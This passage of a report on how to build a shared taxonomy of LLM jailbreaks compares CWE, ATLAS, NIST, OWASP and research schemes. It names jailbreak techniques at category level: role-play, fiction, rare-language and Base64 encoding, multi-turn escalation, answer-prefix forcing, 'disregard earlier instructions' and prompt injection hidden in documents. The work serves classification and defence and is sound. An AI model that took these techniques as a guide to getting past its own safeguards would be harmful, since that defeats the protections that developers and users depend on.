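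Vendors meanwhile took over more of the mapping. A CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, is an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers, often the company that makes the affected product. That company can examine the code, while an NVD analyst often has only a short public description. Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would publish CWE entries for its own vulnerabilities. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the share of CVE records with a mapping from the CNA rose from 53% in the data for the 2024 Top 25 to 67% a year later. CISA and the NVD add mappings to some records afterwards, so the share with any mapping is probably higher.

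The change was timely because relying on one central office had proved risky. In the first half of 2024, many CVE records received no mapping from NVD analysts, which MITRE (2024) considers a possible reason for the sharp fall in counts for most weaknesses. The 25 listed weaknesses had about 27,300 mappings in the 2023 edition and 19,800 in the 2024 edition.

For jailbreaks, the closest equivalent of a CNA is the model's developer, who can see which filter let a message through. But a developer may also want its failures to look minor, and its choice of label can help make them look that way.

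### The 2025 Top 25

The Top 25 ranks weaknesses by how common and how severe they are. Until 2019 MITRE compiled it from surveys. It now counts how many CVE records map to each weakness and averages their scores on CVSS, a standard scale of severity. It rescales both numbers so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest 1, then multiplies:

Score = frequency × severity × 100

A weakness that is rare or mild therefore scores low, no matter how high its other value is. The result also depends on the mappings, since a wrong label adds to the wrong weakness's count.

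The 2025 edition used 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. An automatic check flagged 9,468 of them, or 24%, because their mapping was too abstract, often misused, or different from what the keywords in the description suggested. MITRE asked the 281 CNAs responsible to review these records, and 170 replied, covering only 2,459 records. MITRE's staff examined some of the rest, including 1,884 from a single CNA that often listed a correct, precise entry together with the broader entry above it. They removed the broader entries, which would have counted the same flaw twice. Up to about 4,400 of the flagged records went into the ranking without being rechecked.

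The next table shows the level of the entries that analysts chose. It covers only mappings to the 25 weaknesses on each year's list.

| Level | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Class | 16% | 18% | 13% |
| Base | 75% | 72% | 72% |
| Variant | 5% | 3% | 7% |
| Compound (a composite) | 4% | 7% | 6% |

So most mappings are at the level MITRE recommends, but most already were in 2023. The larger shift came earlier. MITRE (2021) estimated that base weaknesses rose from about 60% to about 71% of the list within a year.

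MITRE also sees a marked improvement in the share of mappings to entries labelled Discouraged, which fell from 10% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. Part of the fall could come from a change in the calculation, because in 2025 MITRE stopped moving precise mappings up to broader entries, but it reports a reduction under the old method too. However, the share of mappings to entries that require careful review rose from 7% to 15%, and these statistics exclude mappings to broad entries that have dropped off the list. The improvement is probably real but smaller than the halving suggests.

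The same change in the calculation shows how much a ranking can depend on the counting rule. Improper Privilege Management (CWE-269) dropped off the list in 2025, when only its own 219 records were counted. Under the earlier rule, which also counted records for all the more specific entries below it, it would have had 633 and would probably have stayed on the list. A table of the most common jailbreaks would depend just as much on whether its compilers counted "role-play" as one class or six.

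### Language models as mappers

The 2025 edition was also the first for which MITRE used a language model. Chris Madden of Yahoo built a tool that could consult all of CWE and had sets of accurate mappings to learn from. It suggested more precise entries for the suspicious records, which the CNAs could accept or ignore. MITRE found the suggestions a good starting point in some cases. Sometimes the tool seemed to draw on technical details in linked documents that a human analyst would probably have missed for lack of time or expertise.

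Summers warned in 2026 that such tools can also spread errors. A model that has learned from abstract or incorrect mappings tends to repeat them, "just faster and at scale". It may treat terms as equivalent when CWE distinguishes them, or guess the weakness from the outcome, as inexperienced people do. He recommends combining the tools with the judgement of people who know the product.

The danger is greatest where existing labels are poor, and years of public CVE records contain the errors that MITRE has been trying to remove. The CWE Root Cause Mapping Benchmark project therefore planned a set of mappings known to be correct, which anyone could use to test an automatic mapper. A new catalogue of jailbreaks will almost certainly rely on models for labelling from the start. Its makers would need a checked set of examples before generating the first large batch of automatic labels, since later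 models may learn from that batch.

### CAPEC, the catalogue that fewer people needed

MITRE also has a catalogue called CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification), which describes the methods attackers use to exploit weaknesses. It is the closest in subject to a list of jailbreaks. For example, with SQL injection, CWE describes the programmer's failure to neutralise a visitor's text, and CAPEC describes how an attacker looks for and exploits that failure.

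Martin and colleagues already planned to link CWE and CAPEC in 2007 and expected the two to be much more valuable together than either alone. MITRE's *About CWE* says the link is meant to help people understand how attackers find weaknesses and how to test for them.

There is little evidence of CAPEC's use. Virkud and colleagues counted thousands of detection rules labelled with ATT&CK, and tens of thousands of CVE records have a CWE entry, but there seems to be nothing comparable for CAPEC. CAPEC's purpose is to connect weaknesses with attacks, yet even this has been done in the terms of the other two catalogues. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a CISA review in which six CWE entries correspond to 26 ATT&CK techniques. This is only one example, and CISA may have used CAPEC to make the connection, since some CAPEC entries refer to ATT&CK.

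The difference is most likely because few people have to fill in a CAPEC number. A CVE record has a field for a CWE entry, and vendors of detection products attach ATT&CK techniques to their rules. CAPEC is mainly useful to designers and testers who think about possible attacks in advance. Their notes usually stay inside the company, so CAPEC may have more users than public records show. But these private notes do not add to a shared body of data that would give others a reason to adopt the same labels.

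CAPEC's overlap with CWE and ATT&CK probably also played a part. An analyst who has recorded the CWE entry for a flaw such as SQL injection gains little by adding the CAPEC entry, because the attack pattern follows so closely from the weakness. For a break-in, ATT&CK also covers what the intruder does afterwards and links it to named groups.

A catalogue of jailbreaks could easily end up like CAPEC, a list that people consult when planning a test and then put aside. To avoid this, its makers would have to get its labels into records that people already write, such as red-team test results, the reports developers exchange and the safety reports they publish with new models.

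## Deciding what to sort attacks by

The designers of a catalogue have to choose which property to sort by before they can define any classes. CWE sorts software flaws by the programmer's mistake, and ATT&CK sorts intruders' behaviour by goal and method. A catalogue of jailbreaks could sort attacks by the form of the input, the mechanism that makes the attack work, the access the attacker needs, the harm the attacker seeks, or the defence that would stop the attack.

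The three analysts each filed the same jailbreak under a different category (translation, role-play and multi-turn attacks) because they had no common property to sort by. The rare language and the story are features of the text, while the number of turns describes how the attacker delivered it.

### Five properties and the people they serve

| Property | Example of a class | Users it serves best | Main weakness |
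|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the input | Requests in a rare language | Incident analysts, engineers who build input filters | Attackers keep inventing new forms |
| Mechanism | Safety training did not cover this kind of text | Red teams, engineers who retrain the model | A transcript does not reveal it |
| Access needed | Attacks that need the model's weights | Evaluators, officials | Attacks that need the same access may have nothing else in common |
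| Harm sought | Help with malware | Officials | The same trick works for many harms |
| Defence that would stop it | Attacks that an output filter catches | Engineers | Classes change whenever the defences do |

An attack's form is the easiest of these to observe. An analyst can identify it from the transcript without knowing how the developer trained the model, and an input filter works on the same text. But texts that look different can exploit the same weakness. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) treats ciphers, Morse code and translation as examples of a single failure of safety training. A red team that tried all three might wrongly believe it had covered three kinds of attack.

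Sorting by mechanism would put those three attacks together. It can also help a red team predict untried attacks and help an engineer decide what to change in training. However, the label then depends on a theory of why the safeguard failed, and that theory may be wrong.

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send messages and read the answers. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can follow its internal calculations. Grey-box access lies in between, for example when a company's interface also shows the probability the model assigned to each word. An evaluator has to hold access constant to compare two models fairly, and an official needs to know whether anyone with an account could repeat an attack. The levels do not rank attacks by strength. Hong and colleagues treat attacks that need more control over a model as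 separate threats, which arise in different deployments.

Officials also care about the harm, but sorting by harm is a poor way to tell attacks apart because many jailbreaks work regardless of the request. A catalogue sorted this way would have to list the same trick under malware, fraud and weapons. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, objected similarly to older schemes that sorted computer attacks by result, such as corruption, leakage and denial of service. Most attacks fit into one of these groups, but knowing the group provides "limited information or insight". Each report can instead have a separate field for harm.

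If attacks are sorted by the defence that stops them, the classes cannot be used to measure that defence. If a class consists of the attacks that the output filter catches, the filter's coverage of the class is 100% by definition. Several defences may also stop the same attack, and a company that replaced a filter would have to sort its old cases again.

### The classic criteria

Howard and Longstaff wanted incident response teams to be able to combine their records. They took over six criteria for a good taxonomy from the security author Edward Amoroso:

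- Mutually exclusive: the categories do not overlap, so a case in one category belongs to no other.
- Exhaustive: the categories together include all possibilities.
- Unambiguous: the definitions are precise enough to leave no doubt about where a case belongs.
- Repeatable: classifying the same case again gives the same result, whoever does it.
- Accepted: the categories are logical and intuitive enough for people to approve of them.
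- Useful: the categories give insight into the field.

Few of the older schemes did well against the criteria. One was a list of 24 terms that included both "virus" and "logic bomb", although a virus can contain a logic bomb. Another had eight categories drawn from real cases. Howard and Longstaff thought a careful list of this kind could meet the first four criteria and still fail to win acceptance, because the categories were not intuitive and had no clear relationship to each other. They expected any taxonomy to fall short on some criteria, since a taxonomy only approximates reality.

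Four years earlier, in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) had made their categories exclusive and exhaustive only "where feasible", and found that this often wasn't feasible at the finer levels. They classified 50 published flaws in three separate ways, by origin (how the flaw got into the system), by when it got in, and by where in the system it was. Two of the flaws appear in two places in the classification by origin.

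Landwehr and colleagues also observed that a taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory" of the things it sorts. Sorting jailbreaks by form assumes that similar-looking attacks have something important in common, while sorting them by mechanism assumes that someone knows why models fail.

Their own scheme shows how easily a list can mix two kinds of thing, since it includes viruses and Trojan horses among the flaws. A later paper, *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, repeats Howard's objection that the flaw is some defect behind the virus, not the virus itself. A list of jailbreaks would have the same fault if it put a technique such as "role-play" next to a weakness such as "poor safety training in rare languages".

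### Whether a case should have only one label

The argument for mutually exclusive classes is mainly statistical. If every incident belongs to exactly one category, the category counts add up to the total number of incidents. Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and CSIRTs*, which links the police with computer security incident response teams, lists mutually exclusive categories among the good practices it adopted, and one of its aims is to produce useful statistics.

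Howard and Longstaff pointed out that attackers combine methods, so an attack would fall into several categories even if the terms did not overlap. Published jailbreaks usually do. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (Zhou, Sun and Meng, 2026) sorts 43 attack methods by which of four weaknesses they exploit, and its table shows 31 of them exploiting more than one.

"Exclusive" can mean that class definitions do not overlap, so that a single feature of an attack fits only one class, or that each case gets only one label. The first requirement is worth keeping, because if a catalogue had both "role-play" and "fictional scenario" without defining the difference, analysts would choose between them more or less at random. The second requirement loses information, and ATT&CK does not impose it.

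Analysts can still produce statistics if they count cases instead of labels. An official can report that 40 of 100 jailbreaks used a story and 30 used a rare language, as long as nobody adds the two figures, since some jailbreaks may have used both.

Zhou and colleagues give each attack all the labels that fit, then place it in the group of its primary weakness. This sorts the 43 methods into four groups of 20, 9, 9 and 5. But they concede that there is no principled way to work out how much of an attack's success comes from each mechanism, so the choice of a primary weakness is a judgement that another team could easily make differently.

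### Classes derived from how developers train models

Wei and colleagues did not derive their classes from a collection of attacks. They considered how safety training could fail in a model that had already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The researchers proposed two ways in which refusal could break down:

- Competing objectives: the attacker makes refusal conflict with something else the model has learned, such as following instructions or continuing a text plausibly.
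- Mismatched generalisation: the request takes a form that the model understands from pretraining but that its safety training did not cover. Their main example is text in Base64, an encoding that computers use to transmit data.

They then designed new attacks from these two ideas, which is a harder test than explaining old ones. They tried the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The researchers used 32 harmful requests from the companies' red-team tests and another 317 that GPT-4 had generated, which they did not look at until they had collected the data. The new attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the red teams, and did better than existing jailbreaks.

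Wei and colleagues also varied individual parts of their attacks to see which mattered. One attack gave GPT-4 rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. When the researchers reversed those rules, GPT-4 gave no forbidden help on any request. This is good evidence that the rules caused the failure, but not that the two classes are separate. The Base64 attack worked best when the model also had to answer in Base64. The researchers attributed this to the influence of an answer's opening words on the rest, which one of their competing-objectives attacks also relies on.

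The models are long obsolete, but the two classes are still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to explain why a model might resist several tricks one at a time but fail when an attacker combines them. NIST separates role-play from translation along the same lines. But two classes are too few for a catalogue, and some attacks fit neither very well.

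Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added a class for such attacks. They describe the training data as a map. Pretraining covers the whole map, and safety training covers two overlapping regions within it, one of helpful answers and one of harmful answers. Each answer has a score between 0 and 1 for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, so an answer can be both. The weaknesses are places on this map:

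- Competing objectives: the overlap, where an answer is both helpful and harmful.
- Mismatched generalisation: the areas that safety training does not cover.
- Lack of robustness: parts of the harmful region with too few training examples, where a small change to a request can turn a refusal into an answer.

A fourth class, mixed attacks, contains every attack that exploits at least two of the three. These classes also come from theory, and the researchers sorted published attacks into them afterwards. Their tables list 18 attacks on the robustness of text models and ten mixed attacks, and the main text discusses others.

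The map explains the three weaknesses, but an analyst cannot use it to look up where an attack belongs. The border between "not covered" and "too few examples" depends on the developer's safety training data, which outsiders normally cannot see. If the developer adds a few examples in a rare language, attacks in that language could move from "not covered" to "too few examples" without anyone outside the company noticing.

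The scheme also changes its sorting property below the top level. It divides competing-objectives attacks by how someone produced the prompt (by hand, from examples, or automatically), and robustness attacks by the attacker's access, the type of change to the text, and whether the result is readable. One odd result is that Peláez-González and colleagues put PAIR under competing objectives and TAP under lack of robustness, although in both of these well-known attacks one language model writes and improves prompts for use against another.

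One of their subdivisions is more practical. It separates mismatched generalisation in the input from mismatched generalisation in the output, where an attacker interferes with the answer while the model is producing it. A check on the user's message may catch the first type but will hardly help against the second. They consider defences when drawing this line, but an attack's class does not depend on whether any particular filter works.

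### Classes derived from published attacks

Zhou and colleagues began with the literature. They searched conferences and preprints from 2023 to 2025 and kept only papers that described a clear attack procedure, named all the models involved and reported measured results. This left 36 papers with 43 methods. Their technical taxonomy first separates weaknesses that come from training from those that arise while the model is answering. It then distinguishes four weaknesses:

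- Out-of-distribution: kinds of text that were rare in training, such as less common languages.
- Implicit pattern: human habits that the model has picked up, such as playing a role or deferring to authority.
- Attention dilution: other material that draws the model's attention away from the harmful part.
- Prefix dependency: the model's tendency to continue from what it has already written without going back to correct it.

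A third level contains nine ways of exploiting these weaknesses. Formulas define the classes. For attention dilution, the formula is:

D = (length of the altered request ÷ length of the original) × (attention to distracting text ÷ attention to harmful text)

Attention is the weight a model gives each part of the text when predicting what comes next. An attack belongs to "context extension" if the first ratio contributes most, and to "context contamination" if the second does.

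The formulas look more exact than the labels can be. Outsiders cannot see the attention weights of a commercial model, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet directly measure some of the other quantities. In their table, all 28 methods that use attention dilution carry the context extension label, and 20 of them also carry the context contamination label. Analysts who used this scheme would learn little from the contamination label without a better way to tell the two labels apart.

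All three researchers labelled every attack independently and then settled their disagreements, a more careful process than is usual for such papers. Some inconsistencies still remained. For example, the text describes an attack called DIA-I as context contamination, but the table does not label it as attention dilution.

Besides this tree, Zhou and colleagues have a second taxonomy, which covers how an attack is carried out. It records whether attackers send one query, several in succession or many in parallel, whether the text reads naturally, whether the models involved are open or closed, and what role a language model plays in producing the attack.

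Hong and colleagues worked from a larger set of papers, which had grown to 272 in the version updated to May 2026. They broke attacks down into their smallest technical components and sorted these first by the attacker's access and then by technique. A separate taxonomy lists nine vulnerabilities of the models. An attack can have several labels from each taxonomy. For example, GCG, an automatic search that adds a string of meaningless characters to a request, needs white-box access, and Hong and colleagues link it to a vulnerability called conditional compliance.

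Separating techniques from vulnerabilities follows the same principle as CWE's separation of attack from cause. But some of the nine vulnerabilities are named after things attackers do, such as psychological manipulation and role-play. Hong and colleagues caution that the labels do not establish what caused a failure.

Their 2025 version also introduced machine-readable threat profiles, which record each attack's assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, query limit, budget, need to avoid detection, and whether they interact with the model once or repeatedly. The accompanying test platform records the model, the attack, the defence, the set of harmful requests, and the judge, which is the program that decides whether an answer is harmful. Two results are directly comparable only if all five and their settings match.

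For an evaluator, this record is more valuable than the class names. Two teams' success rates for role-play are hard to compare if one team allowed a single attempt and the other allowed a hundred. However, the platform tests only single exchanges. This is an important gap, because the scheme includes a class for multi-turn attacks that the experiments do not cover.

### The same jailbreak under four schemes

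The table classifies the jailbreak that combined several turns, a story and a rare language. That example is invented, so the researchers did not classify it. The entries apply their definitions and, where possible, follow how they classified similar attacks.

| Scheme | Rare language | Story | Several turns | Whole case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Mismatched generalisation | Competing objectives | No class | Both classes |
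| Peláez-González and colleagues | Input mismatched generalisation | Competing objectives | No class | Mixed attack |
| Zhou and colleagues | Out-of-distribution, translation-based | Attention dilution, perhaps also implicit pattern | Iterative (the nearest label) | Several labels, one of them primary |
| Hong and colleagues | Multilingual transformation | Hypothetical and scenario-based exploitation | Multi-turn attack | Several labels of equal rank |

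The schemes differ least on the rare language. Three explain it by gaps in training, while Hong and colleagues list it as a technique for disguising a request. Their taxonomy of vulnerabilities also has an entry for translation, but that entry covers attackers who present the harmful request as a translation task, which did not happen here.

The schemes disagree more deeply about the story because they differ on why stories work. In the two schemes built on competing objectives, the model's tendency to go along with the fiction overrides its training to refuse. Zhou and colleagues label DeepInception, which nests fictional scenes inside each other, as attention dilution only, but they label another attack, which has the model adopt a persona, as both attention dilution and implicit pattern. An analyst could cite either as a precedent for labelling the story. Hong and colleagues consider that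 a fictional scenario misleads the model about the user's purpose, and they would add a role-play label if the story also gave the model a character.

Two of the schemes classify prompts, so they have no place for the attack's several turns. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak as an altered version of one forbidden prompt, but this attacker spreads the request over messages that look harmless individually. In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, "iterative" mostly means improving a prompt after seeing the model's response, rather than leading a conversation gradually towards a subject. Zhou and colleagues could also count the long conversation as context extension, as they did for PAIR, but only Hong and colleagues have a class that clearly fits.

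"Mixed attack" is the only single label that covers the whole case, but it is the least helpful one. An engineer looking for rare-language attacks under mismatched generalisation would not find the case there. Under the theory in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, the case would belong there, because the combination itself lies outside what safety training covered.

Simpler attacks are also hard to sort by mechanism. Some jailbreaks make a model begin its answer as if it had already agreed to help. Wei and colleagues class this as competing objectives, because a sudden refusal would clash with both the instructions and the text so far. Peláez-González and colleagues class it as output mismatched generalisation, because safety training mainly affects the first words of an answer. Zhou and colleagues class it as prefix dependency. All three explanations may be partly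 right, but a catalogue organised by mechanism would have to list the attack under one of them and might have to move it later.

In other cases the researchers noticed different features of an attack. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside a scenario. Zhou and colleagues list it as an out-of-distribution attack because it also translates part of the text into Chinese. Peláez-González and colleagues mention the rewriting and the scenario but do not mark it as mismatched generalisation. Anyone can tell from the method whether an attack includes a translation, without a theory of why models fail.

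### One tree or several axes

A tree divides attacks by one property, then divides each group by the next. The alternative is to treat each property as a separate axis with its own list of labels, and to label every attack on every axis.

Suppose a catalogue distinguishes 5 forms, 4 levels of access and 6 mechanisms. As separate axes, these need 5 + 4 + 6 = 15 labels. A tree that covers every combination needs up to 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 end points, or leaves, though it may need fewer because some combinations are impossible. A seventh mechanism would add one label to the axes but up to 20 leaves to the tree.

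The 120 leaves are also enough only if each attack has one form and one mechanism. If an attack can have one or more of the 5 forms and one or more of the 6 mechanisms, there are 31 possible sets of forms and 63 possible sets of mechanisms. With 4 levels of access, that requires 31 × 4 × 63 = 7,812 leaves, while the axes still need only 15 labels.

Security researchers began sorting by several axes long ago. Landwehr and colleagues recorded three things about each flaw, and Hansman, in *A Taxonomy of Network and Computer Attack Methodologies*, used four dimensions for attacks on networks. Howard and Longstaff divided each attack into a tool (8 options), a vulnerability (3), an action (11), a target (7) and an unauthorised result (5). These 34 terms can describe 9,240 combinations, though many would never occur. When an attacker uses several methods, Howard and Longstaff treat the incident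 as a group of attacks, each with its own chain of five parts.

Axes are also easier to search. An engineer looking for rare-language attacks can select that label, whereas in a tree that divides by access first, they would have to collect the attacks from each branch. Axes also let researchers look for relationships between properties. Zhou and colleagues found that attacks that search for effective human-like patterns tended to use repeated queries, with a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. They warn that many of the 43 methods build on one another, so such figures describe the existing research more than jailbreaks in general.

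However, every axis requires another judgement and another piece of information. *An Analysis of the Computer and Network Attack Taxonomy* (Daigle, 2001) examined Howard's work for the US Air Force and found the taxonomies satisfactory, but it also found that the organisations responsible for security information collected only some of what the taxonomy needed. Reports on jailbreaks are likely to have bigger gaps, since an outside researcher often cannot tell which safeguard failed. "Unknown" therefore has to be an acceptable value on every axis, or reporters will guess.

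Some readers will still want a tree, and a catalogue with axes can provide one as a view, as CWE does. It could, for instance, group jailbreaks by access and then by form. Converting a tree into axes works less well, because if analysts filed each case only under its most striking feature, the tree doesn't record the others.

For a shared catalogue of jailbreaks, the form of the input is the best main axis because people outside the developer can observe it. Delivery needs a separate axis, with values such as a single message, several turns and text planted in a document, and the attacker's access to the model needs a third. The mechanism is worth recording as a provisional label, together with the evidence for it, so that a new explanation changes only that field and not the attack's identifier. The harm and the results of defences can go in the report of each case or test.

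The example jailbreak would then have two forms (a story and a rare language), delivery over several turns, black-box access and an unknown mechanism. The separate field for delivery would also have prompted the first two analysts to check how many turns the attack took. The second analyst might still have missed the rare language, because story and language are on the same axis and one answer is enough to fill the field. A checklist with a yes-or-no question for each of the five forms would prompt analysts to check for every form, but it would require four more answers per report.

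## What the existing catalogues offer

Several organisations already maintain lists that include attacks on language models. Extending one would be easier than starting a new catalogue, because it already has a publisher and some users. The lists differ in their scope, their number of jailbreak entries, their definition of a jailbreak, whether they link attacks to defences, and whether they are machine-readable.

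### ATLAS, the relative of ATT&CK

MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2026) applies ATT&CK's structure to AI of every kind, including image recognition and malware detectors. Many entries give the number of the matching ATT&CK entry, so a security team can move between the two catalogues. MITRE bases ATLAS on real attacks and on "realistic demonstrations from AI red teams and security groups". ATLAS therefore treats demonstrations as ordinary evidence, whereas MITRE has discretion over whether ATT&CK includes a technique that no intruder is known to have used.

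The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. In September 2025 MITRE listed 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, so the catalogue grew by more than half in ten months. Many of the new entries concern AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. For example, AI Agent Tool Poisoning has three sub-techniques, one each for tampering with the tool's description, its code and the answers it returns. MITRE excludes some related cases from this technique, such as a harmless tool that fetches poisoned data.

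The jailbreak entry is much less detailed. MITRE added LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) in October 2023, and it still has no sub-techniques. MITRE defines a jailbreak as getting a model to ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviour or guardrails, so that it produces "outputs the model is intended to withhold". This covers both trained refusal and filters, which is an advantage over definitions that mention only one.

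The detail is in the entry's text, which names nine common strategies for writing a jailbreak prompt:

- telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions
- giving it a role or persona
- wrapping the request in fiction or a hypothetical case
- asking for an analysis or examples that implicitly contain the forbidden content
- escalating gradually over several turns
- demanding a strict output format
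- disguising the request through codes, translation or euphemisms
- presenting compliance as necessary for a more important task
- adding words of agreement to the prompt

Most of these strategies describe the form of the text, but gradual escalation is a way of delivering it. The entry also covers programs that search for jailbreaks automatically, and attackers who change a model's weights or remove its safety mechanisms. MITRE says the list of strategies is incomplete.

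None of the nine strategies has an identifier, so an analyst cannot record a strategy in a form that a program can search. The three analysts who disagreed about the jailbreak that combined a story, a rare language and several turns would all file it under AML.T0054, but only because that label is so broad. An engineer who searched the analysts' database for rare-language attacks would have to read every jailbreak in it.

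The single entry also covers attackers with different kinds of access. Someone who retrains a downloaded model until it stops refusing gets the same label as a customer who tells a story to a chatbot, although only the customer faces the developer's filters and monitoring.

ATLAS places jailbreaks under two tactics, Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation. Privilege Escalation fits cases where an attacker jailbreaks an agent to use its tools. Defense Evasion fits less well, because MITRE describes that tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as malware detectors, and a user who talks a chatbot out of a refusal is usually not trying to evade such software.

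### Overlaps between ATLAS entries

Prompt injection is a separate technique, AML.T0051, with three sub-techniques. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user who types the prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker's text reaches the model through another source, such as a website. A triggered injection takes effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's system.

"Direct" and "indirect" describe how the text reaches the model, while "triggered" describes when it takes effect, so an instruction hidden in a document that takes effect only after the user's next message is both indirect and triggered. It could also belong to another technique, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, which MITRE created on the same day in November 2025. That technique is meant for cases where attackers postpone an instruction to avoid detection or get round a control, so an analyst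 has to guess the attacker's reason before choosing.

Injection and jailbreak also overlap. Direct injection explicitly includes users misusing the model to generate harmful content, which is what most jailbreakers do. The first strategy in the jailbreak entry is telling the model to disregard its instructions, which is how MITRE describes many prompt injections.

LLM Prompt Obfuscation, AML.T0068, covers hiding injected instructions from people or guardrails, for example in invisible text, image pixels or Base64. The jailbreak entry also mentions Base64, so an analyst who finds a harmful request in Base64 could choose either technique or both. The description of obfuscation gives no guidance on requests in rare languages, but one of the defensive measures linked to it includes testing "multilingual" instructions.

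ATT&CK also lets analysts give one case several labels, but each label is for a different feature. In ATLAS, the encoding alone fits two entries, so the count for either entry will depend partly on the labeller's habits.

### Links from jailbreaks to defences

ATLAS links at least four mitigations to the jailbreak entry. Generative AI Guardrails covers filters and similar checks, Generative AI Guidelines covers system instructions, and Generative AI Model Alignment covers safety training. In a fourth, an organisation attacks its own system and uses the results to improve it.

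MITRE links AI Telemetry Logging, the recording of a model's inputs and outputs, to prompt injection and its three sub-techniques, but not to jailbreaks. This is a gap, because a developer may learn of a successful jailbreak only from these logs.

The explanations of the links are also very general. MITRE uses the same sentence about safety training for jailbreaks, prompt injection, misuse of an agent's tools, theft of system instructions and data leakage. An engineer learns that safety training can help, but not whether it works better against role-play than against encoded prompts. The advice on testing is more specific and includes trying multi-turn, multilingual, encoded and other kinds of jailbreak.

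MITRE has a separate catalogue of defences called D3FEND. It connects attacks with defences through artifacts, the parts of a computer system that an attack touches and a defence can inspect, such as a file or a network message. If an attack changes a certain kind of file and a defence checks such files, D3FEND can infer that the defence may help. Its page for MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* repeats the description from ATLAS and includes a request for readers to contribute artifacts, but lists none. The page for MITRE's *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* also lists none, so D3FEND cannot infer a defence against either technique.

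Contributors could easily name some artifacts for jailbreaks: the user's message, the model's answer and the conversation log. Filters and account monitoring inspect all three. Trained refusal would be harder to fit in because it is part of the model and does not inspect anything separately.

Tests based on ATLAS are at an early stage. MITRE (2026) has written code that imitates attacks on AI systems, starting with scenarios such as prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. It plans to connect this code to Caldera, its program for imitating intruders. If the tests come to include jailbreaks, developers would have a practical reason to use ATLAS's labels, just as vendors of security products had a reason to use ATT&CK's.

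ATLAS's greatest strength is its data. The whole catalogue is available as a structured text file in which every entry has a permanent number and the dates it was created and last changed. Separate records link techniques to the tactics they serve and mitigations to the techniques they apply to. At least two cross-references in the July file are wrong. For instance, the text on guardrails refers readers to telemetry logging but gives the number of the guidelines entry. The format also means that a simple program could find such errors.

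### NIST's taxonomy

NIST AI 100-2 is a document containing a taxonomy of attacks on AI and a glossary. NIST intends it to establish a common language and inform other standards and practical guides. It covers both predictive AI, such as image classifiers, and generative AI, and describes ways to limit the attacks and their consequences.

NIST first sorts attacks by the attacker's objective. Three objectives apply to both kinds of AI: making a system unavailable, making its output wrong, and obtaining private information. According to a summary by Cisco, a network equipment maker, generative AI adds a fourth, misuse violations. Jailbreaks fit this category well, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with malware wants a correct answer and isn't trying to crash the system or steal its data. ATLAS has no tactic for this aim, which is probably why its jailbreak entry is under Defense Evasion.

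The taxonomy is less suitable for labelling cases because it puts the story, the rare language and the gradual approach in three different parts. NIST counts only attacks by the system's main user as jailbreaks, so it classifies a hidden line on a web page that makes a model write malware only as an indirect prompt injection. An analyst using ATLAS could record it as both a jailbreak and an indirect prompt injection.

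NIST does not intend its terms to be exhaustive. It gives its attack classes identifiers, but a program cannot follow links from a class to real cases or defences as it can in ATLAS. NIST's document would be most useful as a source of definitions and an authority that another catalogue could cite.

### OWASP's ten risks and CWE's weaknesses

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has a Top 10 list of security risks for applications built on language models. Many developers know its older list for web applications, so they may first encounter jailbreaks in this one. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and classifies jailbreaking as a form of it. The entry distinguishes direct from indirect injection and gives examples, including attacks in several languages or in code. It recommends measures such as filtering inputs and outputs, limiting what the model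 may do and having a person approve risky actions.

A list of ten risks is short enough for a manager to read, but it cannot serve as a catalogue of jailbreaks because it puts them all in one entry. That entry also covers injections that have nothing to do with safety rules, such as a hidden line in a CV. The identifiers also follow the ranking, so a label is only meaningful with its year. For example, Sensitive Information Disclosure was LLM06 in the first edition and LLM02 in the 2025 edition.

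CWE approaches the subject from the other side, because it lists flaws and not attacks. Two of its entries come closest:

- CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting: a product builds prompts from outside text in such a way that the model cannot distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. The recruiter's system that obeyed the hidden line in the CV has this weakness.
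- CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output: a product does not properly check a model's output against its rules on security, content or privacy. An output filter that lets a forbidden answer through could fit here.

Neither entry describes a failure of trained refusal. Poor safety training in rare languages is a weakness in the ordinary sense, but an analyst would struggle to find a precise CWE number for it. CWE could still supply the cause for jailbreaks that exploit the software around a model, but for other jailbreaks the cause would often have to stay "unknown".

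### HiddenLayer's taxonomy of prompts

The most detailed maintained list of prompt attacks is APE, a taxonomy from HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) argued in *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* that the entries in ATLAS and OWASP were too coarse to guide defences at the level of individual prompts. They offered APE as a sub-tree that others could place under the existing entries for prompt injection.

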